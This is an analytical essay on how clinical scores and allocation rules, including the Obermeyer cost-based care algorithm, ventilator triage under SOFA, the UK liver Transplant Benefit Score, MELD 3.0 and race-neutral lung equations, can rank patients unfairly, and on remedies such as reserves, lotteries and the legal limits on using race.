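A score with accurate inputs and a sound formula can still rank patients badly if it predicts the wrong outcome. Designers rarely have data on what they really care about, such as need or years of life gained, so they choose an outcome they do have data on. Two such choices looked technical but changed who got help. US health systems chose patients for extra nursing care by predicted spending, and a British scheme for allocating donated livers counted only the first five years after a transplant.

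### Spending in place of illness

Care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, commercial scoring tools were used to assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. Doctors were asked to consider enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th.

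The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Spending seemed a reasonable target because insurers record it precisely and sicker people's care usually costs more.

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked the score's calibration against spending would have approved it.

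Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the score with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so they looked at test results too. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe anaemia and kidney failure.

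Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. It spent $1,801 less a year when patients had the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when they had the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

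If two patients have identical illnesses, but one will cost $12,000 next year and the other $10,856 because she sees fewer specialists, a perfect forecast of spending ranks the second patient lower. Better data or a better algorithm would make a spending forecast more accurate, but it would still rank her lower.

### What a different target changed

To test whether the target was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model.

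| Target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. But the last model predicted spending less accurately, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

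The study's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, which came from a simulation rather than a new model. The simulation replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

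Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They planned to build a health-based target into a later version, and the researchers offered other developers free help, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. But the 84% reduction comes from a test on past data, so it does not show that care programmes have since enrolled different patients. There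 is far less evidence about that than about the original fault.

A programme aims to select the patients whom extra care would help most, and even a count of illnesses is only a proxy for that benefit. Someone with six untreatable conditions may gain less from extra care than someone with two that are badly managed. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the neediest patients benefit most. Ventilator plans give priority to patients at the lowest risk, on the opposite assumption. In both cases the score predicts what will happen to a patient, not how much treatment would change it.

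### How life-years bring in disability, age and race

Many ventilator plans aimed to save life-years as well as lives, which requires estimating how long a patient would live after leaving hospital. The guidelines that Massachusetts published on April 7, 2020 based this estimate on the patient's other illnesses. They added 2 points to a patient's total for a major condition with a substantial effect on long-term survival and 4 points for a severely life-limiting one.

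Points for other serious illnesses could outweigh those for the emergency itself. A score of 7 on SOFA, which measures organ failure, added 2 points. A patient with that score and no other serious illness was in the highest-priority group, but a patient with the same score and a condition worth 4 points had a total of 6 and was in the lowest.

This rule mentions no protected trait, but it affects at least three. A list of serious conditions might include some disabilities, and the same diagnosis can cover a person who is dying and one who may live for decades. Older people tend to have more illnesses, and rates of illness also differ by race. In Miller's intensive care data, for example, Black patients had long-standing kidney disease nearly twice as often as White patients.

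Disability groups filed complaints about such plans with the federal Office for Civil Rights in 2020. One complaint concerned an old Alabama plan that described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates for ventilators. Alabama withdrew the plan that April. Tennessee and Utah later agreed to stop counting long-term life expectancy, and Utah also removed age discrimination from its plan, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy (St. John, 2022). St. John warns that plans need careful definitions to avoid discriminating by age, disability or race.

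Massachusetts changed its guidelines on April 20, 13 days after publishing them. It replaced the list of illnesses with the treating doctor's estimate of whether the patient would live one year or five. The hospitals that Riviello and colleagues studied began using this estimate on April 28. It is closer to the aim than a diagnosis, because it can take account of a disabled patient whose condition is stable. But it leaves more room for a doctor's prejudice, and anyone with a short life expectancy still loses priority, whatever the cause.

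The revision did not obviously make the rule more lenient. Before it, 8.3% of the Boston patients got the full 4 points for other illnesses, and after it, 16.0% got the full 4 points for life expectancy. The two groups were made up of different patients, so the increase may only reflect who was in hospital at the time.

The five-year limit protected healthy older people, because under the revised rule a patient likely to live six more years and one likely to live 50 both got no extra points. The state gave up some life-years to avoid ranking these two patients by age.

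How such a rule affects a group also depends on the size of the shortage. *Applying crisis standards of care to critically ill patients* tested a New York rule and two Massachusetts rules on 211 patients from a hospital's busiest COVID-19 day. One Massachusetts rule used a full list of illnesses, and the other used a modified list. Hispanic patients had the fewest other illnesses. With 50 intensive care beds, they had higher odds of getting one under all three rules. With 100 beds, they had a clear advantage only under the Massachusetts rule with the modified list, where their odds were about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.85).

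### Twelve patients in Boston

The Boston finding rests on very few people. The lowest-priority group included 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) and 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%). The difference was barely statistically significant, with a P value of 0.046 against the usual limit of 0.05. If one of those 12 Black patients had been in a higher-priority group, the P value would have been about 0.10. The difference between Black patients and White patients alone, of whom 25 of 298 were in the lowest-priority group, was not significant (P = 0.07).

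It is also unclear which part of the score was responsible. Similar shares of Black patients (8.6%) and others (8.2%) got the maximum points for other illnesses, the part advocates had worried about. The gaps were wider for life expectancy (20.4% and 15.2%) and the worst SOFA category (8.9% and 6.2%), but chance could easily explain both. St. John describes the study as evidence of racial inequities in SOFA scores, but the study found a significant difference only in the combined total.

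The simulated shortage suggests that the gap could lead to a higher death rate among Black patients when ventilators are very scarce. With 140 too few ventilators, only the highest-priority group would get one. Of the 41 Black patients on ventilators, 18 (43.9%) who actually survived would have died, compared with 58 of the other 203 patients (28.6%). With 30 too few, the numbers were 2 of 41 and 6 of 203, a difference that could be due to chance.

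A lottery led to more deaths overall in both scenarios, and it did not consistently help any racial group. The simulation assumed that every patient denied a ventilator would die, which is plausible because these hospitals were already reserving ventilators for patients for whom other treatment had failed. The study recorded only deaths in hospital, so it could not test whether the life-expectancy points identified patients who would live longer, as intended.

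### Five years of a new liver

The UK's system for allocating livers tries to predict what difference treatment would make. Since March 2018, its National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults on the waiting list by a *Transplant Benefit Score*. For each available liver, an algorithm estimates how long a patient would live with that liver and subtracts how long they would live without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more life-years gained and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

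The algorithm counts survival only up to five years (about 1,826 days), so young patients, who have the most years to gain, don't get the advantage one would expect from such a score. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began and argues that it underestimates the benefit to younger people.

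The statement cites a 2024 modelling study that calculated scores for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The two age groups in the table had equally severe liver disease on the UK's standard blood-test scale. The figures are medians, so the last row is not exactly the difference between the two above it.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
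| Predicted days alive with one, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Suppose the typical older patient would live 12 years with a new liver and the typical younger one 35. The older patient would gain about 11 years and the younger almost 33. Because of the limit, the score counts these gains as only about 3.7 and 1.9 years. It leaves out nearly all of the younger patient's gain but still subtracts all the time that patient could survive without a transplant.

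The Massachusetts ventilator plan also had a five-year limit, but there it only removed younger patients' advantage. A patient who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one will probably die within hours or days at any age, so there is hardly any survival without treatment to subtract. The limit reversed the ranking in the UK because people can live for years with a failing liver.

Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even when their disease was less severe than the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients could score that high only if their disease was severe enough to count as highly urgent. US and continental European programmes showed no such pattern. The prediction that older patients would die much sooner without a transplant may be partly correct, but according to the modelling study, biases in the waiting-list data could have distorted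 it.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out another effect of the limit. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so with the limit, nearly everyone's predicted survival with a transplant is about four and a half years. Because this prediction hardly varies between patients, it has little effect on their order on the list. The algorithm therefore mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant, although its designers had added survival after transplant so that the ranking would not depend on that alone.

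A patient group warned the health service in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year cap would understate the gains of younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues think the scheme's designers may have underestimated the size of this effect. They also criticise public explanations of the scheme for concentrating on the algorithm's inputs, from which patients can learn little about what it predicts.

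Waiting times changed as one would expect. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap later reached 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. (The headline is wrong, since it is the gap that became four times as long, not the wait.)

### In defence of the liver score

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) explains the health service's choice. The service's statisticians simulated allocating livers by survival on the waiting list, by survival after transplant, and by the difference between the two. They compared deaths on the list and life-years under each option, and judged that allocating by the difference was best. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly,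 and patients survived longer after joining the list.

This was a before-and-after comparison, and the scheme also replaced regional sharing of livers with a national list. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the scheme improved results partly by reaching very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers. Later results are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied between 6% and 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. At least one year's patients therefore did no better than before.

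Whether the five-year limit is a fault depends on the score's aim. The British Liver Trust explains that the health service considered three aims: treating the sickest first, getting the most life out of each liver, and giving each liver to whoever would gain the most extra time. It chose the third. But when BBC News asked about younger patients, the health service's chief nurse for transplants replied that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list and help "those who are most in need", which is closer to treating the sickest first. A score that ranks patients by how soon they will die serves that aim quite well but is a poor way to maximise life-years.

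The health service has corrected other faults. The original algorithm predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, so patients with cancer rarely got offers in the first three years. It used separate models for the two groups, fitted to different data, and nobody noticed that together they gave absurd results. An update in October 2022 addressed this but kept the five-year limit.

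A formal review has since proposed larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a September 2025 draft of the review, supports the recommendations that age should not count as an unadjusted variable, that a new score should be based on need, and that patients should be able to appeal. If the health service adopts them, it will resolve the mismatch mainly by changing the score's aim, since a score based on need does not have to predict how long anyone will live after a transplant. The changes may take time. PSC Support complains that some adjustments agreed earlier had not been made after more than five years, and NHS Blood and Transplant statisticians have been working out what effects the review's recommendations would have.

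Patients also want the new score to count quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood and can cause years of exhaustion, itching and infection before it threatens life. A target based only on survival leaves out this suffering. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting life-years for quality tends to give disabled people lower priority, because a year with a disability counts for less. That objection applies to disabilities that would remain after treatment, whereas PSC Support is asking for extra priority for suffering that a new liver could relieve.

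### When the prediction is right

The hardest case is a score with none of these faults. Its inputs are accurate, a given score means the same chance of survival in every group, and it serves the hospital's goal of saving lives. It still ranks Black patients lower on average because they arrive sicker, as a result of poverty, pollution or worse care earlier in life. Riviello and colleagues believe something close to this happened in Boston, although SOFA's uneven calibration elsewhere is a reason to check first.

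The argument for following the score is that any other rule saves fewer people. Imagine 100 Black and 100 White patients who will die without a ventilator, and 120 ventilators. On a ventilator, 80% of the less ill patients survive, as do 40% of the sicker ones. Seventy of the White patients are less ill, but only 50 of the Black patients are. If the hospital follows the score, it treats the 120 less ill patients and 96 survive, 56 of them White and 40 Black. If it gives each group 60 ventilators and treats the less ill first within each group, 48 White and 44 Black patients survive. Equal shares save four more Black patients, but eight more White patients die, and they may have had no part in the injustice.

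A lottery would save fewer lives in both groups. Black patients would get half the ventilators on average, but many of those ventilators would go to people too ill to benefit, and only about 36 Black patients would survive. A group can therefore get a larger share of the treatment and still lose more lives, which may be why the lottery in the Boston simulation did not clearly help Black patients.

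Critics argue that the score harms people twice, because society first made them sick and the hospital then refuses them treatment for being sick. *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines*, by Mills, summarises an article in which Harald Schmidt, Dorothy Roberts and Amaka Eneanya reject the idea that SOFA rankings are objective. In the data they cite, Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2 and White patients 7.5, and triage by SOFA alone gave ventilators to 44% of the Black patients and 54% of the White patients. A hospital that calls this result neutral has decided that the causes of illness do not matter, which is a moral question that predictions cannot settle.

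Critics can also question whether saving the most lives should be the only aim. Riviello and colleagues list equity among the explicit principles of crisis planning. If a plan is also meant to avoid deepening past injustice, a patient's history of disadvantage becomes relevant. Ignoring that history may also do practical harm. If distrust already leads some Black patients to come to hospital late, as the Yale researchers tentatively suggested, a rule that gives them lower priority could make the next emergency worse.

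But if hospitals consider the cause of an illness, they have to decide which causes should count, and that is hard. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, said patients found the liver score especially unfair because younger people were often born with their disease, while older people more often developed it through choices such as drinking. His patients' objection also depends on how people became ill, yet many who want hospitals to compensate for racism would not want them to penalise drinkers. They can reply that people do not choose to suffer discrimination, but poverty and discrimination also affect how much people drink, and a triage team can't work out how much of one patient's illness is due to each.

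Race is a crude substitute for that history. A wealthy Black patient may have had excellent care all her life, while a White patient may have grown up beside a polluting factory with no doctor nearby.

How much a hospital would lose by not following the score also depends on how severe the shortage is. In the Boston simulation, the score clearly did better than a lottery in a mild shortage, and the racial gap was small. In the severe shortage, the score's advantage could have been due to chance, and the racial gap was widest. If larger studies find the same pattern, planners will have a good reason to follow the score in a mild shortage but a much weaker one in a severe shortage, when its use affects the most people.

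## Removing the trait, adding it, or measuring something better

Two complaints about how medical scores use creatinine seem to contradict each other. Kidney equations adjusted it for race, and Black patients waited longer for transplants. SOFA did not adjust it, and many Black patients turned out to be healthier than their scores implied. Taking race out of formulas can't solve the second problem, because SOFA has no race term to remove.

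### One blood test, two complaints

Both complaints arise because Black patients have higher creatinine on average than other patients with the same kidney function. Without an adjustment, this difference makes them look sicker than they are. The old race coefficient overcorrected and made them look healthier than they are. One of the two systems gives priority to patients who look sicker and the other to patients who look healthier, so the same error helps patients in one and harms them in the other.

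| | Kidney list: worst kidneys first | Ventilator plan: lowest risk first |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine left alone (patient looks sicker) | Gains priority | Loses priority, as with SOFA |
| Old race coefficient applied (patient looks healthier) | Loses priority, as with the 2009 equation | Gains priority |

For the 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.7, the coefficient raised his eGFR by as much as a fall in creatinine to about 3.3 would have, which kept him above the kidney cut-off. In a ventilator shortage, the same adjustment would have helped him by cutting his SOFA kidney points from 3 to 2.

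He could reasonably object to the adjustment in one queue and ask for it in the other, but his interests don't determine which number is right. Placement on the kidney list depends on his true filtration rate, which probably lies between the two estimates. A triage team needs to know his chance of survival, and even a perfect estimate of filtration might not give it, since SOFA also ignores age and how long his kidneys have been failing. A repair therefore has to be tested against the outcome the score is used to predict, in the group the repair is meant to help.

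### Points for women on the liver list

The US liver list has a similar problem with sex. Since 2002 it has ranked most candidates, sickest first, by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which uses blood tests, including creatinine, to predict death within about three months. Women tend to have less muscle, so their creatinine makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, large studies found that women on the list had 30% higher odds of death than men.

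Sex was never in the formula, so the transplant network added it. The current version, which took effect in July 2023, comes from Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021), in *MELD 3.0*:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 [if female] + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

Here ln is the natural logarithm, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and albumin is a protein that the liver makes. Creatinine below 1.0 counts as 1.0, and creatinine above 3.0 counts as 3.0. The previous upper limit was 4.0, so the new formula also gives very high creatinine less influence.

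A man with normal albumin would gain 1.33 points if his creatinine were 13% higher. By coincidence, the kidney coefficient was equivalent to a creatinine change of the same size in the opposite direction.

A flat bonus can be right on average but wrong for most of the people who get it. By the 2021 kidney equation, a man has about 27% more creatinine than a woman of the same age and kidney function. For a woman with normal albumin and a creatinine of 2.0, that difference is worth 2.7 points, twice the 1.33-point bonus she gets. A woman with a creatinine of 0.75 gets the same bonus, although she loses no points through creatinine, because her reading and the equivalent man's both count as 1.0. A woman with a creatinine of 3.0 also loses no points, because the equivalent man's higher reading is capped at 3.0. Rodríguez-Perálvarez, de la Rosa and colleagues (2024), in *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity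 scores to address sex disparities*, put women's loss under the older formula at 0.5 to 4.9 points, depending on kidney function.

On average, MELD 3.0 seems to correct most of the disadvantage women had under the old formula. *Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization* recalculated the scores of 650 German women with the creatinine that equivalent men would have. This added a median of 2.2 points to their scores under the old formula but only 0.3 under MELD 3.0.

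The new score was only slightly more accurate overall. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports a concordance statistic (similar to an AUROC) of 0.869 for the new score and 0.862 for the old one. The main argument for the change was that it would move women who were close to death higher on the list.

### What happened after July 2023

Four analyses compare outcomes before and after the change. *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) covers everyone aged 12 or over who was waiting for a liver and no other organ. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) summarises a study of newly listed adults without special exceptions. AASLD (2024), the American liver specialists' association, reported early results from a team led by Allison Kwong, who had helped develop the score. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) followed candidates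 for 180 days.

| Outcome | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 years of waiting (Plasencia) | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 years of waiting (Plasencia) | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Transplant within 90 days (UPMC) | 46.0% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| Died or became too sick within 90 days (AASLD) | 14.4% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
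| Survival to 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.9% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 92.8% |

Women's access to transplants clearly improved more than men's. Both sexes gained from a growing supply of livers, so we need to compare women's gains with men's. In Plasencia's figures, women's transplant rate rose from 85% of men's to slightly above men's.

The evidence on deaths looks contradictory, partly because the studies count differently. In Plasencia's study, deaths and removals per unit of waiting time rose slightly among women, but only because faster transplants cut the total time that women spent waiting. The number of deaths and removals among women fell from 712 to 667, even though more women were on the list. The share of women who died or were removed fell from 8.8% to 7.7%, and the share of men fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, so the gap narrowed.

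In Di Napoli and colleagues' figures, the survival gap between women and men shrank from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points, while survival fell in both sexes. They nevertheless conclude that MELD 3.0 failed, because women still survive less often. They also describe their two comparison periods as equally long, but by the dates they give, one lasted about 320 days and the other about 420. Kwong overstates the improvement by saying that waitlist mortality is now the same for men and women, since it is still 9.1% for women and 7.7% for men.

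The gain may not last. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) found that women's odds of a transplant improved 36% more than men's at first, but that this advantage faded and had reversed by September 2024. The UPMC study, which ended two months earlier, found signs that the gap was still closing. Little more than a year is a short time to measure a trend, and neither result is conclusive.

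Body size explains much of the remaining gap between the sexes. A small patient often can't take a large donor's liver, however high her score. When Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates between the sexes disappeared. Even after the change, candidates no taller than 150 cm had 88.5 transplants per 100 years of waiting, compared with 117.6 for those of 176 cm or more. In comments collected in OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022), Sarah Bernards, Sridhar Tayur and Neil Mehta proposed extra points for short candidates instead. Short men would get those points too, whereas the 1.33 points go to women of any height. Kim and colleagues had tested both height and sex and found that sex had the larger and more consistent effect on deaths.

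Some critics object to the sex term on principle. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* says that such adjustments seem to contradict MELD's original purpose as a purely objective measure of severity. But the same creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman than in a man, so a formula that ignores sex isn't an objective measure of severity either.

Sex is still a proxy for muscle, as the rules for transgender candidates show. A hospital may enter "female" for someone recorded as male at birth who takes feminising hormones, which reduce muscle, and "male" for someone recorded as female at birth who takes masculinising hormones, which increase it. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, found 96 such entries among 28,479 new registrations and no sign that hospitals were using them to gain points. By the end of the study, 69% of the transgender women had received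 a transplant, compared with 49% of the transgender men. With so few patients, the difference could be chance, but a transgender man who loses the 1.33 points before he has gained much muscle would be at a real disadvantage.

### A better estimate, or one input fewer

A score's designers can use a better measurement instead of adding a correction to the formula. For kidneys, that could be cystatin C. For livers, Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues propose GEMA-Na, a score that replaces creatinine with an estimated filtration rate designed for people with liver disease. They compared it with MELD 3.0 in 6,071 adults on Spain's waiting list. Among those without tumours, the concordance statistic was 0.753 for GEMA-Na and 0.726 for MELD 3.0.

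They also simulated the first 90 days of transplants and found that about 15% of the livers would have gone to different patients under GEMA-Na than under MELD 3.0. Of the patients who would have received a liver only under GEMA-Na, 6.3% had in fact died or become too sick for a transplant, compared with 2.2% of those who would have received one only under MELD 3.0. They estimated that switching from MELD 3.0 to GEMA-Na would prevent one in 18 deaths overall and one in 30 among women.

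This is good evidence that better measurement can save lives without a trade-off between groups, but the numbers are small (about 17 patients against 6), and the researchers developed GEMA-Na themselves. They also say both scores corrected the disparity between the sexes, because sex was no longer a statistically significant predictor of death or removal. Women's estimated risk was still 27% higher than men's under MELD 3.0 and 31% higher under GEMA-Na. Only 74 women died or became too sick, which is too few to show that the disparity had gone.

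GEMA-Na also uses sex. Its filtration estimate includes a factor for men, applied where the error arises, so the adjustment scales with each patient's kidney function. The estimate also depends on whether the patient has substantial fluid in the abdomen, which critics consider a subjective judgement. Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues reply that a scan can confirm the fluid. MELD 3.0 has a comparable weakness. The three who wanted points for height warned that hospitals routinely infuse albumin, which could make the sickest patients look better.

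Dropping the suspect input is easier, and it reduced SOFA's racial bias in Ashana's study. But failing kidneys do predict death, though less strongly for Black patients than for white patients. A triage team that ignored creatinine would give a patient whose kidneys had just failed the same priority as an otherwise similar patient whose kidneys worked, and would lose lives in both groups. Giving kidney points less weight would keep some of that information, as MELD 3.0 does by lowering the maximum creatinine value it counts.

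### Lung tests without race

Better measurement can't settle the dispute over lung function, because lung function is already measured well. A patient blows into a spirometer, which records in litres how much air comes out. To judge whether this is normal, the clinic compares it with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the expected amount also depended on race and was lower for Black patients.

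Suppose a man blows out 2.4 litres of air. The expected volume is 3.0 litres under the equation for Black patients, 3.5 under the one for White patients, and 3.3 under an average of the two. The same measurement is therefore 80%, 69% or 73% of the expected volume, depending on the equation.

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single lung-function equation for everyone, GLI Global. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that it is a weighted average of the older race-specific equations. It is race-neutral only in that clinics no longer choose an equation by race. Like the 2021 kidney equation, it lies between the older ones, so it raises results for some groups and lowers them for others.

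*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the race-neutral equation put 22.8% of Black patients in a more severe category and almost none in a milder one. Among White patients, 19.3% moved to a milder category and almost none to a more severe one. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that, in a clinic for underserved patients, normal results became less common among Black patients and more common among White and Hispanic patients.

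The argument for the old equations was that healthy Black volunteers blew out less air on average. But pollution, poverty and poor nutrition may have caused part of that difference, in which case the equations treated damage as normal. Patients' later outcomes are a fairer test than either argument. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* found that Black patients whom the new equation reclassified as abnormal went on to have lung function much like that of Black patients whom both equations classified as abnormal. White patients whom it reclassified as normal resembled those whom both equations classified as normal. These results support the change, though they come from a single centre.

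Black patients with a worse result get earlier diagnosis and specialist care. They can also lose a job, insurance or the chance of an operation, because surgeons may refuse to remove part of a lung from someone whose lungs look too weak. The effects are reversed for White patients, whose results look better.

For people with scarring diseases such as pulmonary fibrosis, the US lung transplant score uses the total volume of air a patient can blow out, as a percentage of the expected volume. A lower percentage means greater urgency, which raises a candidate's priority. The race-neutral equation lowers this percentage for Black candidates and raises it for White candidates, so Black candidates with fibrosis move up the list and White candidates move down. The shift should usually be modest, since the score also counts other signs of urgency, such as the need for oxygen, and expected survival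 after a transplant. But candidates who move up still displace others, because the equation does not change the supply of lungs.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

Miller and colleagues used the two-point adjustment only to measure SOFA's error, and they recommend a new or modified score. A state could still adopt separate cut-offs. The argument for doing so is accuracy, since correcting a score that overstates one group's risk sends ventilators to people more likely to survive.

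Raising the limit by one point for Black patients is the same as subtracting a point from each Black patient's score, so it is a race term and works the same way as the 1.33 points for women.

A correction can save or lose lives depending on its size. Near Pennsylvania's cut-off, the error appeared to be half to three quarters of a point, but SOFA scores are whole numbers. If the true error is half a point, a one-point correction creates an equally large error in the other direction, and a two-point correction is worse than none. A tie-break that puts Black patients first only when scores are equal would fit the error better. Miller's data did not support any correction at scores of 9 to 11.

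The error may also differ between emergencies. Miller and colleagues cite early reports that Black and White patients hospitalised with COVID-19 survived equally often. A correction based on pre-pandemic patients might then have favoured Black patients for no medical reason. The objection to the kidney coefficient, that a group's average is a poor guide to one person, applies here too. Supporters of a correction can reply that the uncorrected score is also wrong about individuals, and more often about those in one group. That is a fair reply where no better predictor is available, but adding age to SOFA already reduces part of its error.

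### Reserved places and lotteries

Correcting a score doesn't help people who really are sicker because of how they have lived. Miller and colleagues note that a triage system can be fair between individuals but unfair between communities, and they describe reserve systems as one answer. In a reserve system, a hospital sets aside some places for a category of patients, such as residents of disadvantaged areas, and ranks patients by score within each category. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver have promoted reserve systems for allocating ventilators.

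The order in which a hospital fills reserved and open places matters as much as the number it reserves, so two hospitals could announce the same reserve and get different results. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators and reserves three for patients from disadvantaged areas. Three of the ten patients with the best scores come from those areas, and two of those three are in the top seven. If the hospital fills the reserved places first, those three patients take them, the other seven take the open places, and the same ten people get ventilators as would have without a reserve. If it fills the open places first, two patients from disadvantaged areas get ventilators that way and three more get the reserved ones, for a total of five.

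In the second case, two patients lose ventilators to two with worse scores. If the first two each had a 70% chance of survival and the second two each had 60%, the reserve lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.2. Defenders of reserves can point out that a hospital accepts this loss openly and can limit it by making the reserve smaller. The main objection is that an address is a crude guide to disadvantage, because some residents of poor areas are well off and many poor people live elsewhere.

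A weaker version uses disadvantage only to break ties. The US National Academies did this in their plan for COVID-19 vaccines, with a Social Vulnerability Index that ranks neighbourhoods on 15 factors, including unemployment and disability. This avoids most of the drawbacks of the stronger version, but it also loses most of the effect unless ties are common.

Lotteries give everyone a chance and need no judgement about who deserves help. How many lives they lose compared with following a score depends on how well the score predicts survival. In the Boston simulation, the loss was clear only in the mild shortage. If two patients have survival chances of 92% and 89%, tossing a coin instead of following the score loses an average of 1.5 lives per 100 such choices. If their chances are 90% and 40%, it loses 25. It therefore makes sense to draw lots only among patients whose scores differ by less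 than the score's error. A one-point difference in SOFA is often no better a reason than a lottery for denying someone a ventilator, though a patient who loses by lot may feel that the hospital has avoided a decision.

Lotteries can also be weighted. Pennsylvania's 2020 framework for scarce COVID-19 drugs raised the chances of people from the most disadvantaged areas by a quarter, did the same for essential workers, and halved the chances of patients expected to die within a year from another illness. Such weighting can favour disadvantaged patients without guaranteeing any of them a dose. A weighted lottery is easier to defend for a drug of uncertain benefit than for a ventilator, where patients' chances of survival may range from almost none for the sickest to very good for the healthiest.

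### What US law allows

No court has ruled on whether a state may give patients priority by race to offset a health disparity. The closest test came from the rationing of the first COVID-19 antiviral pills and antibody treatments. In December 2021 New York's health department told clinicians to count being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor for severe illness, because of longstanding health and social inequities. Scoring systems in Minnesota and Utah gave points for race or ethnicity until January 2022, when both states dropped them amid legal objections.

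New York defended its use of race on the grounds that COVID-19 had killed Black and Hispanic people at higher rates. But part of that difference came from higher rates of infection, and these drugs were for people already infected. Another part came from diabetes and other illnesses already included in the guidance, so adding race could count the same risk twice. Equal survival among hospital patients of different races doesn't settle the question, because the drugs were meant to keep people out of hospital.

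Two New York City residents, Jonathan Roberts and Charles Vavruska, sued. Federal courts dismissed the case because neither man could show that the guidance had harmed him or was about to, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in June 2023.

The same month, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. Under its reasoning, a government may classify people by race only if it has a compelling reason and no workable alternative that relies less on race. Title VI applies the same rule to nearly all hospitals because they receive federal funding. The Court accepts remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law as a compelling reason, but not remedying inequality in society at large.

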